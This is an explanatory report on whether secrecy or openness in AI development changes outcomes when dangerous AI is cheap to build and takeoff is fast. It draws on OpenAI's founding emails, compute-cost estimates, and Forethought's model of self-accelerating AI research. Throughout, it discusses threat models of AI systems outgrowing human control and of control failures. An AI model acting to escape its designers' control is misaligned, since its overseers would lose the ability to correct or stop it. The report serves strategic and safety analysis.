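# Easily Built AI, Hard Takeoff, and Whether Secrecy or Openness Changes the Outcome

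## The question and the terms it uses

AI developers publish some of what they learn and keep the rest secret. How much they should publish is one of the older disputes in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm. In most sciences, publication is the default because it lets other people check a result and build on it. Some researchers think advanced AI is an exception because a published method may also let a careless or hostile group build something dangerous. Others reply that secrecy would give enormous power to whoever built advanced AI first.

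Suppose a small research group works out how to build an AI system that could outgrow human control within weeks of its first run, on hardware a small company could afford. Whether it matters if the group publishes the method depends partly on how far behind other groups are. Secrecy would delay the others by ten years if nobody else would have found the method sooner, but by only a month if a dozen groups are that close, and it is hard to see what anyone would do with a month. If the group doesn't know how to control the system and means to run it anyway, the outcome is probably the same whether or not it publishes first.

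### Takeoff and control

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, too short for institutions such as legislatures, courts or regulators to respond while it happens. Writers differ slightly on where takeoff starts and ends, and they use competing measures of its speed. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, counts from below human level and describes a fast takeoff as lasting "only days or weeks". Under any of these definitions, people in a hard takeoff would have to rely on precautions they had already taken.

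The control problem is how to make an AI system do what its designers intend. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it this way and distinguishes it from the political problem, which is how to get the people or institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. A system that does something none of its builders wanted is a control failure, while one that does exactly what they want can still be a political failure if they use it to rule over everyone else. A good outcome requires a tolerable answer to both problems, and much of the disagreement about publishing is between people who worry mainly about one and people who worry mainly about the other.

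### What a developer can disclose

A disclosure policy is a rule about which information on an AI project the developer publishes, shares with a few or withholds. It is rarely one decision. Bostrom treated openness as having several dimensions, each with its own degrees, and pointed out that even the most open laboratories of the time stopped well short of the maximum, which might mean webcams and microphones running in the lab around the clock. He distinguished these kinds of information:

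- science, meaning the algorithms, models and insights that come out of research, mostly in the form of papers;
- source code, including the software platforms on which other researchers build;
- data, the collections of text, images or records from which a system learns;
- safety techniques, along with analyses of what could go wrong;
- capabilities, meaning what the project's systems can do at a given time and what its staff expect them to do next;
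- goals, under which he also discussed a project's values and the way it governs itself.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, sorted much the same material into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). She also distinguished the part of the code that specifies a system's goal from the part that makes the system good at achieving it. A developer could publish the first and withhold the second, so that outsiders could check the goal without being able to run the system.

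Model weights need a separate entry, which is missing from both lists. A neural network, the type of program behind today's leading AI systems, consists of a fairly modest amount of code and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. For a large model this takes a great deal of computing power. Someone with only the code has to repeat the training, but anyone who has the weights can immediately run the finished system on any hardware big enough to hold it, or train it a little further for their own purposes. The developer can't take back copies of the weights that others already have.

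Developers treat the release of weights as a separate decision. In October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed his board to propose releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers, about as capable as the company's earlier GPT-3. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted the email after it came out in court. Altman expected the release to discourage others from releasing models of similar power and to make it harder for new projects to raise money.

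In this report, "openness" without a qualifier means that a developer promptly releases all its relevant source code and publishes freely on algorithms and ideas, which is Bostrom's shorthand, and also releases its model weights. "Secrecy" means withholding those three things, though a secretive developer may still publish its safety methods and goals. Both words describe a developer's policy. Outsiders may know more or less than the policy implies, because secrets leak and developers sometimes break promises of openness. Krakovna noted that it is hard to verify what a company shares.

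### When a disclosure policy matters

A disclosure policy matters if the chance of a good outcome under secrecy differs appreciably from the chance under openness. With G for a good outcome, the quantity to look at is

P(G | secrecy) − P(G | openness).

A large positive value favours secrecy, and a large negative value favours openness. A value near zero marks a policy-irrelevant case, a combination of conditions in which the two policies give nearly the same chance of a good outcome. Both chances may be high or both very low.

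Publishing can change a good deal without changing this quantity. Imagine that project A, if it keeps quiet, finishes first in 2035, and that if A publishes, project B overtakes it and finishes in 2034. Neither knows how to control its system, both would run it regardless, and either way there is a 2 per cent chance that things turn out well. Publication has changed the winner and the year, and the chance is still 2 per cent. Now alter one assumption. Project A would have used its lead, the time by which the first project is ahead of the next one able to build the same system, to work on the control problem, with an even chance of solving it, and B would not have bothered. The winner and the year change exactly as before, but this time publication cuts the chance of keeping control from about 50 per cent to 2. (The figures are invented. Nobody has measured such probabilities.)

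Arguments about AI policy often stop at who develops AI first. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduce a May 2015 message in which Altman told the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good if someone other than Google did it first. This argument bears on the outcome only if Google would handle the technology worse than whoever replaced it. That may be true, but it needs its own defence, and it would make no difference if nobody could control the system.

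Timing is slightly different, because on some views the arrival date matters in itself. Bostrom observed that almost 1 per cent of the people alive die each year, so anyone who strongly prioritises the present generation has a reason to want a beneficial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) sooner. On a view that counts all generations equally, he thought, the date has no clear importance in itself, and we should focus on the risk to humanity's whole future. The definition above follows the second view, so it counts the arrival date only where that changes the odds.

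The word "appreciably" has no exact threshold. Because human extinction is among the possible outcomes, even a difference of one percentage point would justify a lot of effort if anyone could be confident of it. But estimates in this area are so rough that a one-point advantage for secrecy can't be distinguished from a one-point advantage for openness.

### Four conditions

Whether the difference is large depends mainly on four things. Two concern the recipe, meaning the methods, code and know-how that would let someone with the hardware build a given system.

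1. How hard the recipe is to find. It is easy to find if many groups could work it out independently from what is already public.
2. How costly the recipe is to carry out. It is easy to carry out if a small group could follow it with money and hardware within its reach. "Easy construction" refers to this condition alone, and says nothing about how easy the recipe is to find.
3. How fast takeoff is.
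4. How hard the control problem is, and in particular how much longer a safe system takes to build than an unsafe one.

People often conflate the first two under the phrase "easy to build". *Should AI Be Open?*, a 2015 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, shows why they should be kept separate. It imagines a group of worried elites in the 1920s who set their physicists to work and discover a nuclear weapon that needs no uranium. Discovering it takes a secret research programme, but anyone who understands the principle can build one from the parts of a Model T engine, and a builder who gets a detail wrong blows up half the planet. The elites don't want any single country to monopolise such weapons, so they post the instructions to every household. Publication does the most damage when a recipe, like this one, is very hard to find and very easy to carry out.

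OpenAI's view of which condition would hold it back moved from the first towards the second. An early internal email, which the company later released, said that nobody could build human-level AI yet because key ideas were missing. It added that such ideas come from top people, and that large computing clusters were useful but less important. According to OpenAI (2024), its founders realised in early 2017 that the goal would take vast quantities of computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. Secrecy matters more if ideas are scarce, because a published paper then gives a rival most of what it lacks, while a rival that lacks billions of dollars gains much less from reading it.

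### OpenAI's promise and Sutskever's email

The dispute took its present form in December 2015, when Altman, Musk and others set up OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. Its certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December and attached to its California *Initial Registration Form* (2017), committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Three days later, OpenAI (2015) announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents. Its backers had committed $1 billion.

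The announcement now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the website with a different ending, "as is possible safely". The word "safely" would have made the promise depend on what the developers learned about risk.

Altman and Musk defended the plan in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, who asked whether they would be arming some future Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. Musk answered, in a remark Bostrom quotes, that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have an AI superpower. Both men were addressing the political problem, and they assumed that the people who hold these systems will be able to direct them.

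Alexander objected to that assumption on 17 December. He wrote that if anyone, even Dr. Evil, had a usable degree of control over the first superintelligence, that would already be far better than we have a right to expect. He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if takeoff was slow and control was easy. But he thought it dangerous if there was a hard takeoff and control was difficult, because a careless team could immediately run whatever a careful team had released for the sake of openness.

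On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's post. He told Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for safety and might well increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, gave Musk his view of the post the same day. The whole exchange later entered the record in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints it.

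In his email, Sutskever restated the objection. He supposed that takeoff would be hard and that building AI safely would be more difficult than building it unsafely. Publishing everything would then help an unscrupulous person with enormous computing resources to create an unsafe system, and a hard takeoff would follow. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

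Many readers saw a shortened version of the email. The main text of OpenAI's March 2024 post responding to Musk's lawsuit quoted only from the second paragraph, to show that Musk had never expected the company to give everything away. A day later, Willison (2024) quoted the first paragraph as well. Omitting it changes the meaning considerably, because the second paragraph then reads as general permission to stop publishing as the technology gets close, whereas the first gives a reason for doing so that holds only under stated conditions.

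OpenAI did become less open, though not always for Sutskever's reason. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its usual publishing and make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. This policy reduces openness on some of Bostrom's dimensions and increases it on others. Another reason was competition over who is first. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, a lawyer for the company said at the May 2026 trial that it had removed the open-source aim from its certificate in 2022 to avoid speeding up its competitors. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not address whether the company had been right to become less open.

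Sutskever spelled out two of the four conditions, the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of control. He took the other two for granted. He must have supposed that the recipe was hard to find, because publication can make things easy for an unscrupulous builder only if that builder would have had trouble finding it alone. He also pictured a builder with an overwhelming amount of hardware, which very few people have. If a small group could carry out the recipe on ordinary equipment, there would be far more potential builders, and the case for withholding it would be stronger than he made it. But if many groups could also find the recipe without help, withholding it would stop hardly any of them.

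## What makes a dangerous system easy to build

In the Model T story on Slate Star Codex, the world ends less than a week after the instructions go out. The engine parts had been in people's garages for years without incident because no mechanic knew what to do with them. If the elites had burned their notes, the world would have stayed about as safe as before until someone else funded a research programme of the same size.

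If instead the physics were so simple that any mechanic who tinkered with an engine for a few years would discover the design unaided, burning the notes would achieve very little, because one of the many mechanics would soon discover it anyway. Posting the instructions would only bring the explosion forward by a few years. Losing those years would matter mainly if a government could have used them to round up the engines.

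The ordinary uranium bomb, which the physicists studied first, is different because uranium is scarce enough for one nation to corner the supply. If the elites had posted that design instead, most households would have had no way to use it, and only a government with access to a mine would have gained much from reading it.

With AI as with bombs, secrecy stops only the builders who could carry out the recipe and would not have found it themselves.

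### What a builder needs

Building an AI system takes ideas, computing power, data and engineering skill. Publication passes them on to very different degrees.

Of the things needed to build an AI system, ideas are the easiest to pass on. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a single idea, and anyone can learn it by reading about it.

Computing power is the hardest ingredient to get, because a builder has to buy or rent it. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training a system takes an enormous number of them.

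Data falls in between, because much of the text that language models learn from is on the public internet, but developers pay heavily for better material. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, notes that the training data supplier Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

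Engineering skill includes keeping thousands of chips busy at once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical blog post from February 2026, guesses that this work can make a hasty first version of a training program run 20 times faster. The gains stop once every chip is fully busy.

The same post gives an example in which all four inputs changed. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 in early 2019 to train GPT-2, a language model that was impressive at the time. Seven years later, a small public project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using one machine with eight chips for three hours. The post suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6 in this roughly 600-fold fall in cost, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors are a plausibility check, and nobody has measured them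 separately. If they are even roughly right, better algorithms explain only a small part of the fall, and most of it would have happened even if a developer had kept its algorithms secret.

### How discovery favours a team

Bostrom gave a small model of how hard a recipe is to find, which he described as too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI needs k key ideas, and a researcher comes across any particular one of them at a constant rate of r per year. After y years, the chance that a lone researcher still lacks that idea is e^(−ry), where e is about 2.718. The chance of having found it is therefore

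p = 1 − e^(−ry).

The model treats the ideas as independent, so the chance of having found all k is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. A team of n researchers who tell one another everything finds ideas n times as fast. Its chance of having any particular idea is

q = 1 − e^(−rny),

and its chance of having all of them is q^k. Dividing one by the other gives the team's advantage over the lone researcher, (q/p)^k.

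Suppose r is 0.01, so that a researcher would need a century on average to find a given idea, and compare a team of 50 with one person over ten years. Then p is about 0.095 and q about 0.993. If the AI needs only one idea, the team is a little over 10 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If it needs five, the team is about 120,000 times as likely to succeed, with a 97 per cent chance compared with about 1 in 130,000.

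Having many researchers doesn't help much if they work separately and the system requires several ideas. If it requires only one, 50 isolated researchers are as likely to find it as a team of 50. If it requires five, the chance that at least one of the isolated researchers finds them all is about 0.04 per cent. Each may find one or two, but nobody combines them.

If someone publishes four of the five ideas, the lone researcher needs only the last one, and their chance of success rises from about 1 in 130,000 to nearly 1 in 10. Bostrom makes the same point without the numbers in his main text. He argues that under closed development, a group's odds grow more than in proportion to its size, unless the successful design is extremely simple. If everyone draws on a shared stock of ideas and the winner adds the final one, the odds grow roughly in proportion to size. Openness therefore helps small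 groups most when the last missing piece is an idea and enough hardware is already in place, a situation known as a hardware overhang.

The model can also represent the mechanics who need no instructions. If r rises from 0.01 to 0.1, as might happen when the surrounding science is already in the textbooks, the lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding all five ideas within ten years, and the team's advantage drops from a factor of 120,000 to about 10. If 50 people work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is above 99 per cent. In this model a recipe is easy to find if r is high or k is low, and withholding it then gives little lasting protection.

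Real ideas are less independent than in this model. One discovery often points to the next, so a lone researcher has a better chance than p^k. Researchers also spread ideas by changing jobs and talking to friends. The model leaves out computing power, so it covers who would find a recipe but not who could carry it out.

### When unsafe AI is the easier kind

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considered both halves together. Her subject was AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. She worried about a world in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build the safe kind, and thought it particularly likely under these conditions:

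- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software limits progress in AI more than computing power does.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a more direct extension of existing techniques than safe AGI.
- Organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long, so nobody gets a considerable lead. Their security may be poor, or thieves may go as far as extorting researchers.

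The last condition matters because more people can end up with a recipe than could have found it themselves. Even if only one laboratory in the world could have discovered the recipe, many others can have it a month later if that laboratory can't guard its files.

Bergal added a related case in which somebody does build safe AGI first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe systems that others build soon afterwards.

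Her evidence was the state of machine learning in 2020, when large organisations did most of the leading work but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far less money. She offered this as an intuition and asked readers whether the scenario deserved attention. One remedy she mentioned was investing heavily in security and secrecy. This makes sense if most potential builders depend on stolen or published software, but it would do much less to stop people who could write that software themselves.

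Since 2020 the second condition has come to look doubtful, at least for the approach the big laboratories follow, because they now spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Whether a dangerous system becomes easy to build this way depends on how quickly the cost falls for later developers.

### How fast the computing bill falls

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took the equivalent of one high-end H100 chip running for 246 million hours and cost about $490 million. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures are rough because xAI's public statements were often vague.

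At the same price per operation, 10²³ FLOP would cost about $100,000. A small company could do that much computation by renting 64 such chips for a month. If the computing power needed to match Grok 4 falls by a factor of g every year, it will take ln(5,000) ÷ ln(g) years to fall 5,000-fold, to 10²³ FLOP.

Published values of g vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It reports that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which makes g about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and standard tests on a single scale to compare systems that had never taken the same tests. Its main method gives a g of about 6.

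The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The analysis sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by test score and tracked the least computing power that had yet reached each score. That amount fell by a factor of 60 per year on a weighted average across the score levels, and by a factor of 16 at the median.

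| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until 10²³ FLOP matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 7.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 4.8 |
| Epoch AI, newsletter's best guess | 10 times | 3.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3.1 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2.1 |

Counted from Grok 4's release, the wait ends in 2033 at the threefold rate, the slowest of these, in 2030 at a sixfold rate and in 2027 at the fastest. It may be somewhat shorter, because Grok 4 used more computation than it needed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training computation. Starting from GPT-5 takes about a year and a half off the slowest estimate. Chips also get cheaper. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more computation each year, a builder with a fixed $100,000 waits about six years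 at the threefold rate instead of nearly eight.

### Why the published rates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figures also include gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. MIRI was also measuring catch-up, meaning how few resources someone needs to reach a level that another developer has already reached. Progress at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown that the next level is possible, may happen at a different speed.

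Catch-up is the right measure for estimating when small groups could build a known system, but some of it relies on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its computing budget. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main 2025 estimate, while MIRI included them because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. MIRI's choice is reasonable as long as followers can use the leader's system. If the first project lets nobody use its AI, followers can't distil it, and one of the slower rates is probably a better guide.

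The data are also thin. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports yearly falls in required computation that range from about 2 times at one score level to about 30,000 times at another. The higher figure is partly a coincidence of timing, since Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level and a rival matched it about a week later with far less computation. A critic replied that such scattered results show the method is unreliable. Removing Grok 3 and another computation-heavy model lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median looks more reliable. The author and the critic then made similar forecasts for the following year, with the author expecting a twentyfold fall and the critic about a thirteenfold one.

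The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it relies on only 12 models from three generations of one model family. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The wait for a $100,000 Grok 4 would be about 12 years at the low end of that interval and about 2 years at the high end.

A deeper problem is that some improvements are worth more to people with bigger computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the design it replaced, the LSTM, in small training experiments. The transformer's advantage was about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, and it kept growing with scale. So some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new methods came from developers spending more on computing for an old one. At the scale of 2023's large models,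 the move to the transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the gain, measured logarithmically. Most of the rest came from correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

If a few large ideas produced most of the gains, k in Bostrom's model is low and those ideas are already public, both of which help small builders. But such improvements have their full effect only at great scale, so they may do less to bring a given capability within a small budget. The experiments went up to only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a chip of the kind that trained Grok 4 can perform in about half an hour, so applying their results to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation.

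*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses these findings to argue for a much lower rate. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, improvements in the core learning method have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. At that pace the 5,000-fold fall would take more than 30 years. The estimate comes from someone who reports no experience of training such models, and it leaves out better data and distillation, which a follower would rely on. It is reasonable for a small group that has neither.

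All these calculations concern the cost of matching a system that already exists. Grok 4 is a convenient benchmark, but nobody has shown that a system at its level could outgrow human control. Nobody knows how much training computation a system that could would need, because none has been built and test scores are a poor guide to real-world abilities. If the first one takes 10²⁹ FLOP, copying it for $100,000 would become possible after about 13 years if the cost fell threefold a year, 8 years if it fell sixfold, and 3 years if it fell sixtyfold. If a different kind of algorithm could do it with 10²³ FLOP, a $100,000 copy would be possible immediately.

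### How little computing might be enough

The human brain is the main evidence that much less computation could be enough. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares several ways to estimate the answer. One estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another scales up from parts of the brain, such as the visual cortex, whose work existing programs can roughly imitate. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.

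Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ operations per second, so ten such chips would supply his central figure.

The amount of computation a brain uses is only an upper bound on the minimum needed for general intelligence, since evolution may not have found the most efficient design. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* uses the brain's computation in this way. It also mentions a far lower estimate from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, and a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that is orders of magnitude higher.

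Carlsmith noted that his figure covers only running a system, and that training one takes far more computation. The figure also leaves out the memory and fast connections a computer would need. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, described the science as very far from settled. Most importantly, nobody knows how to write the software.

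One can roughly estimate the computation needed for training by treating the first 30 years of a human life, about a billion seconds, as the training run. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 took, and would cost about $1 million at the same price. Across Carlsmith's plausible range, the cost runs from $10,000 to $100 million. But a newborn's brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and a builder would have to obtain that starting design somehow. If researchers could work it out through thinking and small experiments, it would count as a set of ideas, and the computing bill would stay low. If they had to search for it by brute force, the bill could be enormous.

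The subtitle of *Foom & Doom 1*, "Brain in a box in a basement", describes a future in which a small team uses very little computing power to build a system that far exceeds human ability. Building such a system would be extremely easy once someone knew the method. But nobody has found the method after decades of AI research, which is some evidence that it isn't easy to find.

### The first builder and the second in 2026

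For now, being first is very expensive. The $490 million for Grok 4 covered only its training run, and a laboratory also has to pay for the experiments that precede one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of 2026 have probably used more computation than Grok 4's.

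Even so, the number of systems at this scale is rising quickly. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend holds, there will be about 30 such models at the start of 2027 and more than 200 at the start of 2030. Several may come from the same company, so there may be fewer builders than models.

Matching an existing system is much cheaper than building the first one. In the data behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the first model to score 65 on a widely used index of ten tests was xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. By the end of September, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/130 of what Grok 4 used. At Grok 4's price per operation, that much computation would cost under $4 million.

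The comparison makes catching up look easier than it is. Grok 4's figure includes a lot of post-training, which the figures for most other models leave out, and the two models may differ in ways the index doesn't measure. DeepSeek also has expert engineers and years of earlier work, which a newcomer with $4 million would lack. If a developer has released a model's weights, others can use it without training their own, though such models usually trail the best private ones.

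In 2026, the recipe for a leading system is more like the uranium bomb than the Model T bomb, because only a handful of organisations could follow it from scratch. For any particular system, that protection is temporary. At the published rates, a recipe that costs $490 million to follow when its developer publishes it might be affordable for a small company two to eight years later, and by then nobody can withdraw it.

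## What a hard takeoff is, and whether it can follow from easy construction

In a hard takeoff, AI goes from human-level ability to far beyond it within months. Building a human-level system cheaply isn't enough to cause one, because the builder also needs a way to improve it that quickly. Suppose a small company spends $100,000 on a system about as able as a good office worker, and nobody finds a way to improve it much for ten years. Courts and legislatures would then have a decade to respond.

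### Three meanings of the phrase

People use "hard takeoff" to mean that AI improves within a very short time, that it jumps above its earlier trend, or that the growth stays inside one project. A takeoff of days to months is hard even if AI stays on its earlier trend or the growth spreads across several projects.

A short takeoff matters because institutions run on fixed schedules. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. A two-week takeoff would be over before a regulator with such a rule could hold its first meeting about it. They also imagine the past century running ten times as fast, which would have given President Kennedy about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis.

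In a Slate Star Codex post, Alexander defined a hard takeoff as a "subjective discontinuity", a jump in how much ability a given amount of research progress yields. In his example, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun.

That example is short and involves a jump, but a takeoff can be short without one. Eth and Davidson describe such a takeoff in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches how to prepare for very advanced AI. In their scenario, the software improves in ordinary small steps. Each step makes the next come sooner, and within months the AI is far more capable.

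Whether growth stays inside one project depends partly on what the AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes a feedback loop in software alone from loops that also include chips. A laboratory can improve its own software in private. Better chips require factories and suppliers, so it is harder for one company to keep the gains to itself.

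A few projects can also widen their lead over the rest without a hard takeoff. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander, Hibbard (2016) thought a fast takeoff unlikely but still expected a few large AIs to shape the world. He expected the earliest systems to earn money that would pay for more intelligence, leaving latecomers further behind.

### Effort and resistance

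Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a simple relation for the speed of a takeoff, which *Foom & Doom 1* writes out as

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. It includes the work of human researchers and, once the AI is capable enough, the AI's own work. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. The relation is qualitative because neither quantity has a unit, but it implies that if both double, the pace of improvement stays the same.

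A takeoff can therefore be fast because the effort is enormous or because the system's resistance to improvement is very low. A small group can't supply as much effort as a large laboratory, so it would need a system that is easy to improve.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Eth and Davidson analyze a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, whose AI can do all the work of improving AI software. They start with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs.

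If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy discoveries have already been made, two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing but progress slows, which Forethought calls a fizzle.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two AIs finish them in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Taken literally, the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Physical limits would stop a real system well before that, but it might improve enormously first.

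The condition for speeding up is that each doubling of the software takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson express it with a single number, r, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. A doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. The AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

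2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The same question arises for other positive feedback loops, and Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* also discusses loops outside AI.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month. Forethought describes the cases of 0.7 and 3, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

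| r | Days taken by the second to fifth doublings | Time to a 32-fold improvement | Time to a million-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41, 55, 74, 100 | 10 months | 91 years |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5 months | 20 months |
| 1.4 | 25, 20, 17, 14 | 3½ months | 5½ months |
| 3 | 19, 12, 8, 5 | 2½ months | Under 3 months |

Whether r is above the threshold greatly affects how far the software eventually improves, but it affects the first few doublings much less. Even at an r of 0.7, the laboratory has software 32 times as good within a year. If a 32-fold improvement is enough to take AI from human level to far beyond it, a takeoff could happen in months even though progress slows throughout.

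The speed of the first doubling matters just as much. If that doubling took a year instead of a month, a million-fold improvement would take about five and a half years at an r of 1.4, which is too slow to be a hard takeoff.

The assumption of a month comes from the size of large laboratories. Forethought roughly estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so in early 2025 a company that could train one could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years, compared with perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who work on AI software. They guessed that the extra labour might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

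They also mention that this could fail if the first AI to match human experts needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people. Better software would shorten that time, but the takeoff would start more slowly.

### What the evidence says about the loop

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of people working on it grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently some AI systems learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. According to Forethought, preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r for language models is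 at least as high as for image recognition.

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration. But the image recognition range includes values above and below 1, and a headcount is a crude measure of research effort because it ignores how good the researchers are. The image recognition figure also describes the resources needed to train a system, while the toy model concerns those needed to run one.

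The result is also very sensitive to the assumed rate of AI software progress. Suppose r is 1.4 when the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls threefold a year. With the same growth in research effort, r would be about 0.3 if the fall were 1.3-fold a year, the 30 per cent yearly gain estimated in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and almost 3 if it were tenfold. The published rates of progress therefore differ too much to settle which side of the threshold language models are on.

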